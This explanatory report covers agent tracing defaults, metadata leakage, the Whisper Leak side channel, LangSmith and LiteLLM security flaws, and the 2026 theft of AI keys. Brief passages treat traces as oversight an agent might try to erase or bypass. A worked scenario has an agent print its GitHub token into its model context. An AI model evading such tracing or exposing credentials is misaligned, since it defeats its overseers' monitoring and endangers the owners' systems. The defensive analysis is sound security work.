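OpenAI's Agents SDK traces model outputs, tool calls, guardrails (checks on an agent's inputs and outputs) and handoffs between agents, according to Grafana Labs' *Observing agentic AI workflows with Grafana Cloud*. OpenAI's documentation says that tracing is on by default, that the spans for model and tool calls can contain sensitive inputs and outputs, and that the SDK uploads them to OpenAI's backend, where developers can inspect them in a dashboard.

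A developer can turn tracing off everywhere with `OPENAI_AGENTS_DISABLE_TRACING=1`, or for a single run in the code. Setting `trace_include_sensitive_data` to false keeps the spans but drops the text. The function `set_trace_processors` replaces the upload to OpenAI with another destination. `add_trace_processor` adds a destination while the upload continues, so a team that sees traces arriving in its own system could easily believe that they no longer go to OpenAI. OpenAI does not offer this tracing to customers with Zero Data Retention.

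How much the default matters depends on whose model the agent uses. If the shop already uses OpenAI's models, the trace creates another record at OpenAI, which colleagues with access to the dashboard may be able to read, but it doesn't add a new recipient. If the shop uses the SDK with another company's model or one it runs itself, the default upload sends OpenAI text it would not otherwise receive. The upload fails without an OpenAI key, but a key set up for another purpose is enough.

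OpenAI has a decent case for uploading full traces by default. Somebody building a first agent gets a trace with no setup, and many failures are hard to diagnose without the text it contains. But developers who never learn about the upload send that text to OpenAI without knowing it.

Grafana Labs' integrations for Claude Code, Codex, Copilot and other coding agents default to `metadata_only`, which covers the model, token usage, tool names and timing. Users can choose to send more with `no_tool_content` or `full`. The `no_tool_content` setting is worth testing with an invented password, because most copies of a secret are in the history sent with later model calls rather than in the tool result.

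Grafana's general SDK, for people who write their own agents, captures system prompts and messages unchanged. A team could therefore send one service both metadata from its coding agents and full conversations from the product it is building.

Google's agents-cli is a tool for creating and deploying agents. According to Google's *Observability*, every project exports traces to Cloud Trace, Google's hosted trace store, without any configuration, even when the agent runs locally. Prompts and responses have a separate log, which is off in local runs. Deploying the agent turns that log on in a mode that records only metadata. This mode doesn't control what the traces contain, so developers may want to check a few spans in Cloud Trace.

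A careful default doesn't protect users who override it, which they may do by following a tracing vendor's setup instructions. Braintrust, which sells a hosted tracing service, gives users a block of settings to copy for Claude Code. The block turns on prompts, tool details and tool content, with a note underneath that all three may put sensitive data in the traces. LangWatch's *Claude Code Monitoring with OpenTelemetry* offers to connect the agent with one command, which is convenient but makes users less likely to notice which settings they have turned on. Many teams probably send whatever the vendor's setup turns on, regardless of the defaults the agent's maker chose.

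### Spans from the model's provider

So far, a program on the customer's side has produced every span. Anthropic's *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (14 October 2026) announced a public beta in which Anthropic's servers can produce them too. The Claude Platform, Anthropic's service for developers, includes the Messages API, which programs use to send model requests, and Managed Agents, for which Anthropic runs the agent loop.

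Customers can get the spans through API tracing, SDK tracing or both. With API tracing, an administrator adds a destination in the Claude Console, the platform's control panel, and Anthropic's servers send spans to that destination. With SDK tracing, Anthropic's library produces spans inside the customer's program. Digital Matters' *Claude OpenTelemetry Tracing Is in Beta* (2026), a guide for web agencies, compares what each method can record. The last two rows below are based on that comparison.

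| Step | API tracing | SDK tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Model call from a program built on Anthropic's SDK | Yes | Yes |
| Model call from any other program | Yes | No |
| Web search that Anthropic runs | Yes | No |
| Tool that the SDK's tool runner executes | No | Yes |
| Tool that the customer's own code executes | No | No |
| What a command changed on the endpoint | No | No |

Suppose the repair agent is a program that calls the Messages API and runs its own tools. API tracing produces spans for the 20 model calls but not for the 19 tool executions. Anthropic's servers receive the model's request to run the test and, in the next call, the test's output. They have no record of how long the test ran or whether the developer approved it, and they can't check that the output is what the test printed. The customer's instrumentation has to add the spans for tool executions. If both kinds of tracing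 are on, Anthropic's spans and the SDK's arrive in the same trace.

Claude Code can join its traces to Anthropic's in a similar way. When it connects directly to Anthropic, it sends a trace identifier with each model request and records the identifier it gets back. It also passes an identifier to the commands it runs, so an instrumented test program can attach its spans under the right tool call. GitHub's *Built-in telemetry support* shows the same technique for applications built on Copilot.

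When model requests go through a gateway, Claude Code leaves out the identifier by default because some proxies reject headers they don't recognise, so the owner has to turn it on. Snowflake's *Add telemetry to your agent harness* describes how the company's gateway logs each model request on the server and, if the owner allows it, accepts Claude Code's spans into the same table. The owner can then use the combined record to find out why a session cost four times the usual amount, or which shell command took 60% of the agent's time. Identifying the command requires its text, which Claude Code also leaves out by default.

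API tracing is harder to tamper with because Anthropic's servers produce the spans. Even an agent that controls the laptop cannot stop them from tracing the requests it sends them. API tracing doesn't cover requests to another company's model, or a script the agent has already started that needs no further model calls. It is available only on the Claude Platform, including the version sold through Amazon's cloud. Customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry have only SDK tracing.

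Administrators control this export from the Console, where the default setting is "Metadata only". An administrator who switches to full content can send the text of requests to an outside vendor without changing anything on developers' machines. Digital Matters advises agencies to get a client's written agreement first. Because the spans start on Anthropic's servers, a Collector that accepts connections only from its own laptop cannot receive them. Keeping the spans in-house requires a receiver that Anthropic can reach over the internet.

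The beta is still changing, and span names may change too. According to Anthropic's announcement, the SDKs export automatically, but Digital Matters describes an SDK option that turns export on, so a team should check what its programs emit after an upgrade. The list of ready-made destinations is also growing. On 4 November, Daws (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Databricks MLflow for native Claude traces* that it now includes MLflow, a tool for tracking machine-learning work.

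### What metadata gives away

"Metadata only" is the most common safe setting, but it can reveal a fair amount. With every content switch off, Claude Code's log events still include the length of each prompt and reply, the byte size of each tool's input and result, token counts, durations, and whether a person or a rule approved each action. Anthropic replaces the names of custom agents and third-party plugins with placeholders, but the names of user-defined skills appear as written, so a skill called `layoff-letters` would reveal its purpose. In the desktop app, events can also list the folders a user has selected, which may be named after clients.

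Exact sizes can also identify files. Suppose someone with access to the metadata also has a copy of the web shop's repository, which contains 2,000 files whose sizes are spread evenly between 0 and 50,000 bytes. For any one file, the expected number of others with the same size is about 2,000 / 50,000 = 0.04, so the size alone identifies it about 96% of the time. Real file sizes bunch together, which makes this less reliable, and an outsider without the files learns much less.

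Deleting the size fields doesn't fully hide the configuration file's size. The input to model call 6 consists of the input to call 5, the model's reply, and the contents of the file, so subtracting the first two token counts from the total gives roughly the size of the file. The metadata filter described earlier still lets these token counts through to the remote service.

### Whisper Leak

*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, Microsoft, November 2025) is the best-known demonstration that sizes and timing can reveal a conversation's subject, in this case from network traffic. It considers an eavesdropper, such as an internet provider or someone on the same Wi-Fi network, who can see encrypted traffic to a chatbot but cannot decrypt it. Chatbots usually send a reply in small pieces as the model writes it. Encryption hides the words but does not hide the size of each piece or the time between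 pieces.

The researchers generated 100 ways of asking about one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering, and took 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora for comparison. They recorded the encrypted replies of 28 models and trained three types of classifier to recognise the topic from packet sizes, timing or both. For many models, the best classifier scored above 98% on the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines how many of the conversations it flags are on the topic with how many of the on-topic conversations it finds.

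The paper also considers a harder and more realistic case, with one target conversation for every 10,000 others. It reports that for many models, a classifier could find 5 to 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms.

The first result is strong evidence that the signal exists. The second is less certain because the sample is small for such a rare event. Even if a classifier raised no false alarms on all 11,716 unrelated questions, the usual 95% upper limit on its false-alarm rate would be 3 / 11,716, or about one in 3,900. At that rate, 10,000 ordinary conversations would produce about 2.6 false alarms and at most 0.2 correct ones, so most of the people flagged would be innocent. The true rate may be far lower, but this test is too small to show that.

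The researchers tried padding the replies with random data, sending several tokens at once and inserting fake packets. Each measure weakened the attack without stopping it. OpenAI and Microsoft have since added random filler to streamed replies.

These numbers do not carry over directly to spans, because the classifiers used the sequence of packets within a reply, while a span normally has only totals for the whole call, such as its duration and number of output tokens. The test also used single questions to a chatbot, whereas an agent's session can mix many subjects. A vendor holding the metadata of one model call therefore has much less information than Microsoft's eavesdropper had.

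Over a whole session, the repair's trace gives the order, tool name and duration of 19 tool calls and exact token counts for 20 model calls, often under the developer's email address. An eavesdropper on the network would have to guess most of this. A hosted service could also train a classifier on data from customers who send full text, then try it on customers who send only metadata. Whether this would work, and how well, is an open question. Random filler in the network traffic would not prevent it, since the spans contain the true token counts.

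Rounding the token counts before export would make the configuration file harder to identify. If the Collector removes the byte sizes and rounds each call's input tokens to the nearest 100, the total for the repair's 20 calls is off by at most 20 × 50 = 1,000 tokens, or 0.24% of 420,000, which hardly matters for a budget. The subtraction then gives the file's size only to within 100 tokens either way, a range of roughly 800 bytes, and about 32 of the shop's 2,000 files fall within it.

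## Hosted tracing services: the LangSmith flaws and the Braintrust breach

Many teams send the full text of their traces to a hosted service because they need it for debugging. LangSmith, a hosted service from LangChain, stores such traces on a very large scale. Three flaws in LangSmith or its client code became public in 2026. Each could have exposed traces or files, but there is no public evidence that attackers used any of them. Attackers broke into Braintrust, another tracing service, in May 2026, and at least 14 other AI developer platforms reported security incidents that autumn. In these incidents, what attackers are known to have taken is mostly keys that customers had stored on the platforms. A thief can use these keys to run AI models at the customer's expense.

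### What LangSmith stores and how traces reach it

LangSmith stores the full trace of each agent run and groups the traces of one conversation into a thread, according to LangChain's *The Agent Lake* (November 2026). It also stores outcomes, such as a user's thumbs-down, a score from another language model, or whether someone merged a coding agent's changes. For the web shop repair, it could hold all 40 spans, including the database password inside them, and a record that the developer accepted the fix.

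LangSmith takes in traces from billions of agent runs a month. Nobody can read that many, so LangChain also offers software that searches and scores them. Pooling traces makes rare faults much easier to study. If an agent makes a certain mistake once in 10,000 runs, a developer who runs it 20 times a day would see the mistake about once in 500 days, while a central store that receives a million runs a day would collect 100 examples daily. LangChain has an interest in this argument, but it also applies to an owner who pools traces on its own server.

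Applications can send traces through LangSmith's SDK, which uploads the record of each traced step when the step ends. If one application calls another over the web, the SDK can put trace details in the request's headers, short fields sent with the request, so that the second application's spans join the same trace. This is called distributed tracing. People read the traces in a browser. Some customers run LangSmith on their own servers instead of using LangChain's cloud.

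Customers can mask chosen inputs and outputs, but Miggo Security, which found one of the flaws, notes that traces often keep the raw details developers need for debugging. These can include database queries, customer records and source code.

### A link that could give away an account

LangSmith Studio, the service's interface for developers, can work with different servers. It used to accept a server's address from a link without checking whose server it was. A hostile web page could therefore open Studio with the attacker's address filled in. If the visitor was logged in, their browser then sent the attacker a session token, the temporary credential that keeps someone logged in. The user didn't have to type a password or approve anything. The flaw's public identifier is CVE-2026-25750.

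An attacker with the token could read tool inputs and outputs, copy system prompts, change settings and delete projects. The token worked for only about five minutes, but a script could probably download and search some traces in that time. A database password in one of those traces would still work after the token expired.

The ability to delete projects is also worrying. Owners move traces off the endpoint partly so that the agent can't erase them, but someone who takes over a developer's account can still delete them.

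Miggo Security reported the flaw to LangChain on 1 December 2025. Its account gives two dates for when LangSmith's cloud service was fixed, 15 and 20 December. LangChain released a patch for self-hosted copies on 20 December and published a security advisory on 7 January 2026. Studio now refuses any address the customer has not approved.

Self-hosted copies had the same flaw, and their owners had to install the update themselves. The advisory came out 18 days after the patch, so owners who first learned of the flaw from it had been running a vulnerable copy all that time. A firewall may have protected some of them. If a company's LangSmith server accepts connections only from the office network, an outsider with a stolen token still has to get into that network within the five minutes before the token expires.

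### A request header that could redirect traces

CVE-2026-25528 was a flaw in the LangSmith SDK. According to GCVE's *LangSmith Client SDK Affected by Server-Side Request Forgery via Tracing Header Injection* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, an incoming request's headers could list extra destinations for a trace. The SDK accepted these from any sender and sent the trace data to them when the traced operation finished. An outsider who could reach an application that used distributed tracing could therefore make it send its traces to a server they chose.

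Suppose the web shop also runs a support agent that looks up orders. A customer normally sees only the agent's reply. With this flaw, the customer could have received the whole trace, which also contains the agent's instructions, its database queries and every row they returned, and may include other people's orders.

The redirection seems to have applied only to the operation that the request started. If so, an attacker would have received traces of their own requests but not the shop's whole archive, which may partly explain the flaw's medium severity score of 5.8 out of 10.

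A firewall rule that let the application contact only approved addresses would have blocked this. Self-hosting LangSmith would not have prevented it, because the trace would have gone straight from the application's server to the attacker. The metadata filter in the Collector would not have helped either, because the SDK would have sent the extra copy itself. The firewall rule would also have covered the account-takeover flaw, for which Underhill (2026), in *Hack the AI Brain*, recommends restricting outbound traffic in this way.

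### Server files that could end up in a trace

The third flaw, CVE-2026-59152, was in TracingMiddleware, an SDK component that runs on servers. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-59152* (2026), an entry published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute on 6 July, an attacker could send a request that made the server upload a file from its own disk to LangSmith as a trace attachment. The attacker might not have needed to log in, depending on how the server's owner had set up distributed tracing.

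To retrieve the file, the attacker also needed permission to read traces in the owner's LangSmith workspace. INCIBE's examples are a low-privilege member, a contractor and a colleague's compromised account. The web shop might hire a contractor to review conversations in which its support agent failed. The contractor could also have used this flaw to fetch the configuration file with the database password from the agent's server. Self-hosting LangSmith would have kept the file within the company's systems, but the contractor could still have read it.

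In the repair, the password entered the trace because the agent opened the file, but here a secret can leak without an agent opening anything. The shop would therefore have had to keep secrets out of both the model's context and any file that the traced application's server could read.

The severity score is 5.0, presumably partly because the attacker needed access to the workspace. That requirement offers little protection at a company where every developer can read every trace.

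### AgentSmith, an earlier flaw

The Hacker News, a cybersecurity news site, reported on an older LangSmith flaw that Noma Security discovered and named AgentSmith. LangSmith includes LangChain Hub, a public library where people share prompts and agents. An attacker could share an agent set to route its model requests through a proxy the attacker controlled. Anyone who tried the agent would then send the attacker their prompts, any documents, images or voice recordings they attached, and possibly their OpenAI key. If they copied the agent into their company's workspace, the leak could continue there.

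Noma Security reported the flaw on 29 October 2024, and LangChain fixed it on 6 November. LangChain also added a warning for users who copy an agent with a custom proxy. Turning off tracing would not have prevented the leak, because the proxy intercepted the model requests themselves.

### How much the lack of known victims means

| Flaw | What an attacker could reach | Repair | Evidence of use by attackers |
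|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSmith | A user's model requests, through a shared agent | LangSmith's servers, November 2024 | Noma Security named no victims |
| CVE-2026-25750 | A user's LangSmith account, through a link | Cloud service, December 2025; version 0.12.71 for self-hosted copies | LangChain found none |
| CVE-2026-25528 | An application's traces, through a request header | Python SDK 0.6.3; JavaScript SDK 0.4.6 | The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed none on 10 February 2026 |
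| CVE-2026-59152 | A server's files, through a request and access to the workspace | SDK 0.8.18 | None in INCIBE's entry |

The entries in the last column vary in how strong they are as evidence. LangChain runs the cloud service and can search its logs for signs of account takeover, but it presumably doesn't have the logs from customers' own servers. CISA made its entry the day after the header flaw became public, too early to cover attacks by people who learned of it from the announcement. An attack on that flaw might leave no record in LangSmith's logs, because the stolen trace would never pass through LangSmith.

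Publicly known flaws are also a poor way to compare vendors. LangSmith's published flaws show that outside researchers have examined it and that LangChain fixed what they found. A smaller service with no CVEs may be safer, or nobody may have looked for flaws in it.

### The Braintrust breach

Braintrust's setup instructions for Claude Code turn on content capture. On 4 May 2026, after a report of suspicious behaviour, the company discovered that someone had gained access to one of its Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud accounts. SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach* reports that the company emailed customers the next day with technical signs of the attack to look for and steps to take.

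The account probably gave the attackers access to customers' organisation-level keys for AI providers. A tracing service may hold such keys because it runs models on a customer's behalf, for example to score a trace or compare two prompts. The provider identifies the customer by the key and bills them for anything done with it, no matter who uses it.

*Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks* (Paganini, 2026) quotes the company's notice. Braintrust had confirmed that one customer was affected. Three more had reported suspicious spikes in their use of AI providers, and the company was still investigating these. It had found no wider exposure, but told every administrator with stored provider keys about the breach and advised all customers to rotate the organisation-level keys they used with Braintrust.

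Braintrust also locked the account, changed its own internal secrets and brought in incident-response specialists. It planned to show customers who last changed each stored key and when.

The passages that Paganini and SecurityWeek quote are about keys and do not mention traces, so they leave open whether the attackers read any traces. Customers are much more likely to notice a stolen key, because their bill goes up when someone uses it. A copied trace may leave no visible sign, so public accounts of breaches probably understate the theft of traces relative to the theft of keys.

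Jaime Blasco of Nudge Security told SecurityWeek that every evaluation, monitoring and gateway tool a company adopts becomes a "credential warehouse". His warning is fair for tools that store provider keys, but a tracing service doesn't need one to receive and display spans. If the shop wants LangSmith or Braintrust to score its traces with a model, it can create a separate key for that purpose with a low spending limit. A thief could spend only up to that limit, and the shop could cancel the key without stopping its agents.

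### What stolen keys are worth

A much larger series of thefts followed in the autumn. Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, counted at least 14 platforms for building and hosting AI applications that reported security incidents in October and early November 2026, according to the Argentine news site Infobae. iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys* later put the count at 15. Wiz found no common vulnerability and not enough evidence to attribute all the intrusions to one group.

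In many of these incidents, the attackers looked for environment variables, the settings in which a hosting platform stores its customers' passwords and keys. Most of the reported losses came from stored credentials, not traces. Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other companies, reported that an intruder had read environment variables from evaluation jobs in a limited number of accounts. It found no evidence that the intruder had accessed models, training data or queries.

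Wiz followed two of the stolen keys. According to Infobae's timeline, both were first misused 30 minutes after the theft, each in a single request from a home internet address used to test keys from several organisations.

One key then received between 14 and 120 calls a day, which Wiz interprets as checks that it still worked. Bulk use began on the fourth day, with about 800,000 calls in 30 hours, around 90% of which succeeded. The other key reappeared after seven days in what looked like a resale pool. A single address used it for about 1.7 million calls in 13 hours, more than a million of which succeeded. Wiz estimates that the calls in the two cases cost over $100,000 at list prices, or roughly 6 cents per successful call.

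Some victims lost much more. Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant describe a thief who made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, leaving the victim with nearly $1 million in charges. According to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026), the thief was supplying Jet Night, a resale service that offers unlimited use for about $60 a month. Jet Night can charge so little because the victim pays for the models. It would need more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions to cover a bill of that size.

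Railway, an application hosting company, estimates that attackers ran up $740,000 of unauthorised use on its customers' keys. The intruder decrypted variables from at most about 100,000 workspaces, which is not a count of confirmed victims, according to TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000*. The intruder searched the database for variables whose names matched AI providers' keys.

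When Railway published its account, Amazon and Google had begun refunds, OpenAI was reviewing claims individually and Anthropic was still in discussions. OpenRouter, which resells access to many models, was enforcing its no-refund policy. iTnews reports that Railway promised to cover whatever the providers did not.

Another of the companies, OpenCode, makes an open-source coding agent. It also runs Console, a service that stores a team's provider keys so that individual developers don't have to. In October, attackers entered an old system that OpenCode was shutting down. The incident affected 1.4% of Console users, all of whom had connected outside providers, and the company notified them by email. Infosecurity Magazine cites a co-founder of the company as saying that the agent was not involved.

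Deleting a stored key from a platform does not cancel it, as Fireworks warned its customers. A stolen copy keeps working until the owner revokes the key with the provider that issued it.

An owner's agent traces are little help in spotting this kind of theft. Thieves call the provider from their own programs, which lack the owner's instrumentation and so send no spans to the owner's trace store. The provider's usage records do include these calls. A single call from an unfamiliar address is easy to miss there, but in the first of Wiz's two cases, such a call came days before the expensive traffic.

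Trace stores could still become a source of keys. Railway's intruder searched variables by name, and another intruder in Help Net Security's account searched a company's data warehouse for passwords. Either method would work on stored traces. If an agent prints its environment variables while debugging, the output may include the key to its own model. A trace that records content would then store that key, which is the kind of credential these thieves sell.

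### The Mixpanel breach, which exposed no conversations

Mixpanel, an analytics company, learned on 9 November 2025 that an attacker had entered part of its systems and exported a dataset. OpenAI had used Mixpanel to study how people used the website where developers manage their access to its models. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) lists the information that may have leaked:

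- names and email addresses
- approximate location, down to the city
- operating system and browser
- the websites that had referred the user
- user or organisation identifiers

The dataset did not include conversations, API requests, usage data, passwords or keys. The data was product analytics from a website, not agent telemetry, but it shows what a breach of metadata can look like. An attacker could use it to write a convincing email to a developer at a particular company, and OpenAI warned its users about this risk.

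A list of developers' names and addresses could also help an attacker send them a malicious link like the one in CVE-2026-25750. LangSmith still had that flaw when the Mixpanel data leaked, although nothing connects the two.

Mixpanel gave OpenAI the affected dataset on 25 November, 16 days after it discovered the intrusion, and OpenAI published its notice the following day. In December, OpenAI clarified that the breach had also affected some ChatGPT users who had submitted help-centre tickets or logged in to the developer website. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and began wider security reviews of its vendors.

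A hosted tracing service that stores only metadata could leak a similar list, because telemetry such as Claude Code's includes the developer's email address. If a team needs only total costs, it can remove the address in the Collector. Security staff who need to know whose agent behaved strangely can replace the address with a code and keep the list that links codes to names on their own server.

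### What a specialist host can do better

LangChain repaired the account-takeover flaw for all its cloud customers at once. Miggo Security points out that centralisation made this possible, but had also left everyone on the platform vulnerable at the same time. In its advisory, LangChain describes LangSmith as "security-critical infrastructure" and says it continues to invest in preventive controls and security reviews. This is a vendor's description of itself, but the speed of the repair gives it some support.

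Check Point Research, part of a security company, found another set of flaws in LangGraph, LangChain's open-source framework for building agents. Together, they could have let an attacker take over a server running LangGraph and obtain API keys, conversation histories and customer data. According to Biuro Prasowe's *Czy AI staje się naszym największym wrogiem?*, a Polish press release on the findings, the flaws affected certain self-hosted setups but not LangChain's managed platform, which stores its data differently. LangChain has released fixes, which self-hosting customers have to install.

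A host may also have better access to help after a breach. Reuters surveyed 16 cyber incident response, technology and insurance firms about October 2026, and most reported large increases in breaches. The head of one, Sygnia, said the firm turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had from January to June (The Business Times, *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge*, 2026). A small company that discovers an intruder on its own trace server in such a month may not find anyone to investigate. A large host can employ its own investigators or pay a response firm in advance to be available.

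Zeabur, one of the hosting platforms on Wiz's list, was a small company that named only seven employees on its website. It suffered a breach in August 2026 and another in October that affected 321,810 accounts and more than 3.2 million environment-variable records. Zeabur believes credentials stolen in the first breach may have enabled the second. Its founder accepted full responsibility, and the company announced that it would close by the end of the year, according to Cybernews' *Vibe coding platform Zeabur collapses after back-to-back breaches expose 3.2M records* (2026). Its customers had to move their applications and replace their keys.

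For a single company, the choice depends on whether a host's better security outweighs the extra attention it attracts from attackers. Suppose a host has a 1% chance of a breach each year and a company running its own server has a 5% chance (both figures are invented). Among 1,000 companies, an average of 10 a year would be exposed if they all used the host, assuming a breach exposes everyone, and 50 if they all ran their own servers. Each company is safer with the host, even though a breach there would expose all 1,000 at once. But a store holding 1,000 companies' traces is also a more valuable target, which raises the host's chance of a breach above 1%.

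The incidents of 2026 do not show how often hosted platforms lose data compared with companies' own servers. Wiz's list covers platforms that reported an incident, but not similar platforms that had none or companies that lost data from their own servers. Vendors with many customers usually have to announce a breach, while a company that loses its own traces may never disclose the loss or even discover it.

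Miggo Security advises owners to remove sensitive data before it reaches the monitoring service, and Underhill gives similar advice. Miggo sells security products, but this precaution reduces the harm from a breach whether a host or the owner stores the traces. It would not have stopped the file-upload flaw, which let an attacker take files straight from the server's disk. It also makes the traces less useful to an observer who needs the full text.

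## Self-hosted logs open to the internet: LiteLLM, METR and Chainstack

A company can keep its records away from a tracing vendor by running its own monitoring software, but outsiders may still be able to reach the server that stores them. Three organisations reported such problems in 2026. LiteLLM, which makes a widely used gateway, published malware after an attacker broke into one of its internal systems. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, found that its public website for reading agent transcripts could have exposed unpublished data to visitors. Chainstack, which runs blockchain servers for other companies, lost customer data after an attacker got in through a monitoring dashboard that still had its default password.

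Only METR's case clearly involves agent traces. LiteLLM first blamed its gateway's logs, but two days later it published a different explanation, in which the incident began with a leaked key.

### How LiteLLM came to publish malware

LiteLLM's gateway gives applications one interface to models from many providers. Teams can run it on their own servers, where it holds their provider keys and can log every request and response. The company also has an experimental Agent Platform for running agents.

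The Vanguard USA (2026) recounts the events described in LiteLLM's root-cause analysis of 23 October. On 27 May, a configuration file containing the master key to one deployment of the Agent Platform went into a public code repository. The team noticed and flagged the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. An attacker used it to enter the platform on 10 October, 136 days after the file was exposed.

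The platform filed pull requests (proposed code changes) using a token that belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The attacker extracted the token and gained owner-level access to every repository. With that access, the attacker ran automated build jobs that sent out secrets, and obtained the tokens of two more engineers. A separate account for the agents, limited to the repositories they worked on, would have given the attacker much less access.

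In March, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, apparently through a maintainer's compromised account, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update*. The company then tightened its release process so that only an account tied to a particular office laptop could publish. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* explains that the company loosened this rule in the week of the October attack so that two engineers could ship fixes daily. Any two engineers could then trigger and approve a release between them, and the attacker had the tokens to act as both.

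On 21 October, the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the protection on LiteLLM's code and replace the release workflow. The new workflow took its source from `Berri-AI/litellm`, a lookalike of the real `BerriAI/litellm`. The attacker used one stolen account to trigger the release, a second to approve it and a third to delete the workflow's records.

LiteLLM (2026) confirms that its own pipeline built, signed and published the malicious version, 1.107.0. The signature therefore proved that the file came from LiteLLM's pipeline, but not that the pipeline had used the right source code. The code labelled 1.107.0 in the real repository was clean, so inspecting it would not have revealed the malware.

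The malicious version was on PyPI, the public repository for Python packages, from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. The infected Docker images (ready-to-run copies of the gateway) were available from 11:46 to 14:20, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*. One of them was tagged `latest`, so a server set to fetch the newest image could have installed it automatically.

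Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the malicious version from public PyPI statistics. The figure leaves out the Docker images, and it doesn't show the number of victims because automated build systems often download the same package many times. TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026) puts LiteLLM's usual volume at 92 million downloads a month, or about 220,000 in the 103 minutes the package was online if downloads are spread evenly. On that estimate, the malicious version was downloaded only about a fifth as often as LiteLLM usually is, probably because many projects specify an older version.

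TecnoAndroid also reports that several security firms detected the attack within six minutes. If the 49,000 downloads came at an even rate, about 46,000 of them would have come after that. The early detection helped only those who heard about it before their next automatic install.

The malware ran whenever Python started on an infected machine, even if nothing there used LiteLLM. It collected cloud credentials, SSH keys and the login files of coding agents, and tried to copy the provider keys stored in a gateway's database. According to LiteLLM's analysis, quoted in Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three*, the attacker wanted "upstream inference API tokens", or keys for running models. About four and a half hours after the first thefts, someone began testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which models the credentials could reach, the same kind of misuse as in that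 autumn's wider wave of breaches.

### Two accounts of the stolen tokens

LiteLLM gave a different explanation on 21 October, while it was still investigating. It had found an unfamiliar user account on an internal gateway that anyone on the internet could reach, and it believed the attacker had taken the GitHub tokens from that gateway's logs. Early news coverage repeated this explanation.

| Question | First account, 21 October | Root-cause analysis, 23 October, as reported |
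|---|---|---|
| Which system did the attacker enter? | An internal LiteLLM deployment | A deployment of the Agent Platform |
| How? | Unconfirmed; LiteLLM suspected a recently patched flaw | With a master key published in May |
| Where did the owner's token come from? | The deployment's logs | The Agent Platform, which used it for pull requests |
| Where did the other two tokens come from? | The same logs | Build jobs that the attacker ran |

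LiteLLM calls the later post the "canonical source of truth" and says that parts of its earlier updates were "inaccurate or incomplete". It has left the first post online as a record.

The malicious release is well established. Several outside firms examined the files, and LiteLLM admits that its own pipeline produced them. Both accounts also agree that the attacker used three engineers' GitHub tokens and that the company had loosened its release rules that week. The claims about the leaked key and the break-in on 10 October depend on LiteLLM's analysis, which is the best account available. The company had little reason to invent such an embarrassing mistake.

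It is not established that any tokens were stolen from logs. The later account gives another source for all three tokens, although The Vanguard USA's report doesn't specify where on the platform the attacker found the owner's token. The two accounts may concern the same server, since LiteLLM's *Moyai is now open source* describes the company's managed agent platform as running agent sessions on the gateway.

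The first reports therefore overstated how much the incident shows about the danger of logs. It is better evidence for giving agents their own limited credentials and revoking exposed keys immediately.

### How a GitHub token can enter a gateway's log

In its first account, LiteLLM also said it had observed Claude Code putting a user's GitHub token in a response body in certain situations. The response body of a model call contains the model's output, so a gateway that stores response bodies would store the token too. This can happen whether or not it played a part in the October attack.

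A model can copy out a token only if the token is in its context. Running the single command `gh auth token` in GitHub's command-line program can put it there, because the command prints the logged-in user's credential. The published descriptions don't specify which situations LiteLLM saw, but the web shop repair could plausibly produce one.

Suppose the agent is searching GitHub for earlier reports of the failing test. In model call 10, the model outputs the command `gh auth token`. The program on the laptop runs the command and sends the resulting token back to the model. In call 11, the model writes a web request to GitHub that includes the token in plain text.

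If the agent sends its full history each time, the token passes through the gateway 20 times:

- once in the response body of call 11
- 10 times in the request bodies of calls 11 to 20, which include the printed token
- nine more times in the request bodies of calls 12 to 20, which also include the command the model wrote

An owner who stops logging response bodies but still logs request bodies would remove only one of the 20 copies of the token. To keep the token out of the gateway's log, the owner has to stop logging both.

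The agent could also have written `$(gh auth token)` inside the web request command. The laptop's shell would then have filled in the token, and neither the model nor the gateway would have received it unless the command printed it.

A leaked GitHub token can do more damage than the shop's password, which gives access to only one database. If the token can be used to change and publish software, an attacker could use it to get into the machines of everyone who installs that software.

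Credentials can also reach a log without passing through the model. In March 2026, LiteLLM reported that when a custom guardrail returned the full request record, the gateway could log the request's headers, including API keys in plain text. The headers could appear in the gateway's spending logs and in its OpenTelemetry traces, where anyone with access to the trace store could read them. Turning off the logging of prompts and responses might not have removed the headers, because they were part of the guardrail's result.

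### METR's transcript viewer

METR lets the public read transcripts of its AI evaluations in an online viewer. A transcript of an agent's test run contains much of the same material as a trace that includes content. According to Infosecurity Magazine, METR disclosed on 31 August 2026 that the viewer also exposed a way to query its database in SQL, the standard language for searching databases.

The interface was read-only, but it had a bug that could have let visitors read unpublished evaluation data. The bug also put sensitive model data at risk, because METR had loaded some into the database by mistake.

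An independent researcher reported the flaw, and METR took the interface offline and paid the researcher a bounty. Attackers who were targeting METR at the time had probed the interface, apparently without finding the bug, and METR found no evidence that anyone had accessed sensitive information. Since METR could see the probes, it would probably also have seen a successful query, so its finding is more reassuring than a vendor's statement about servers the vendor cannot inspect. But a query that looked like an ordinary visit might be hard to identify.

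The viewer was for the public, so a login page would not have solved this problem. The risk depended on which data the public software could reach. Suppose the web shop publishes 20 sample traces from a database that also holds 10,000 private ones, and relies on a filter to show only the samples. If the filter fails, the private traces are exposed too. If the shop copies the samples into a separate database, the same bug exposes only the samples, provided nobody loads private traces there by mistake. METR now runs its public applications in an environment separate from its internal systems.

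### Chainstack's test dashboard

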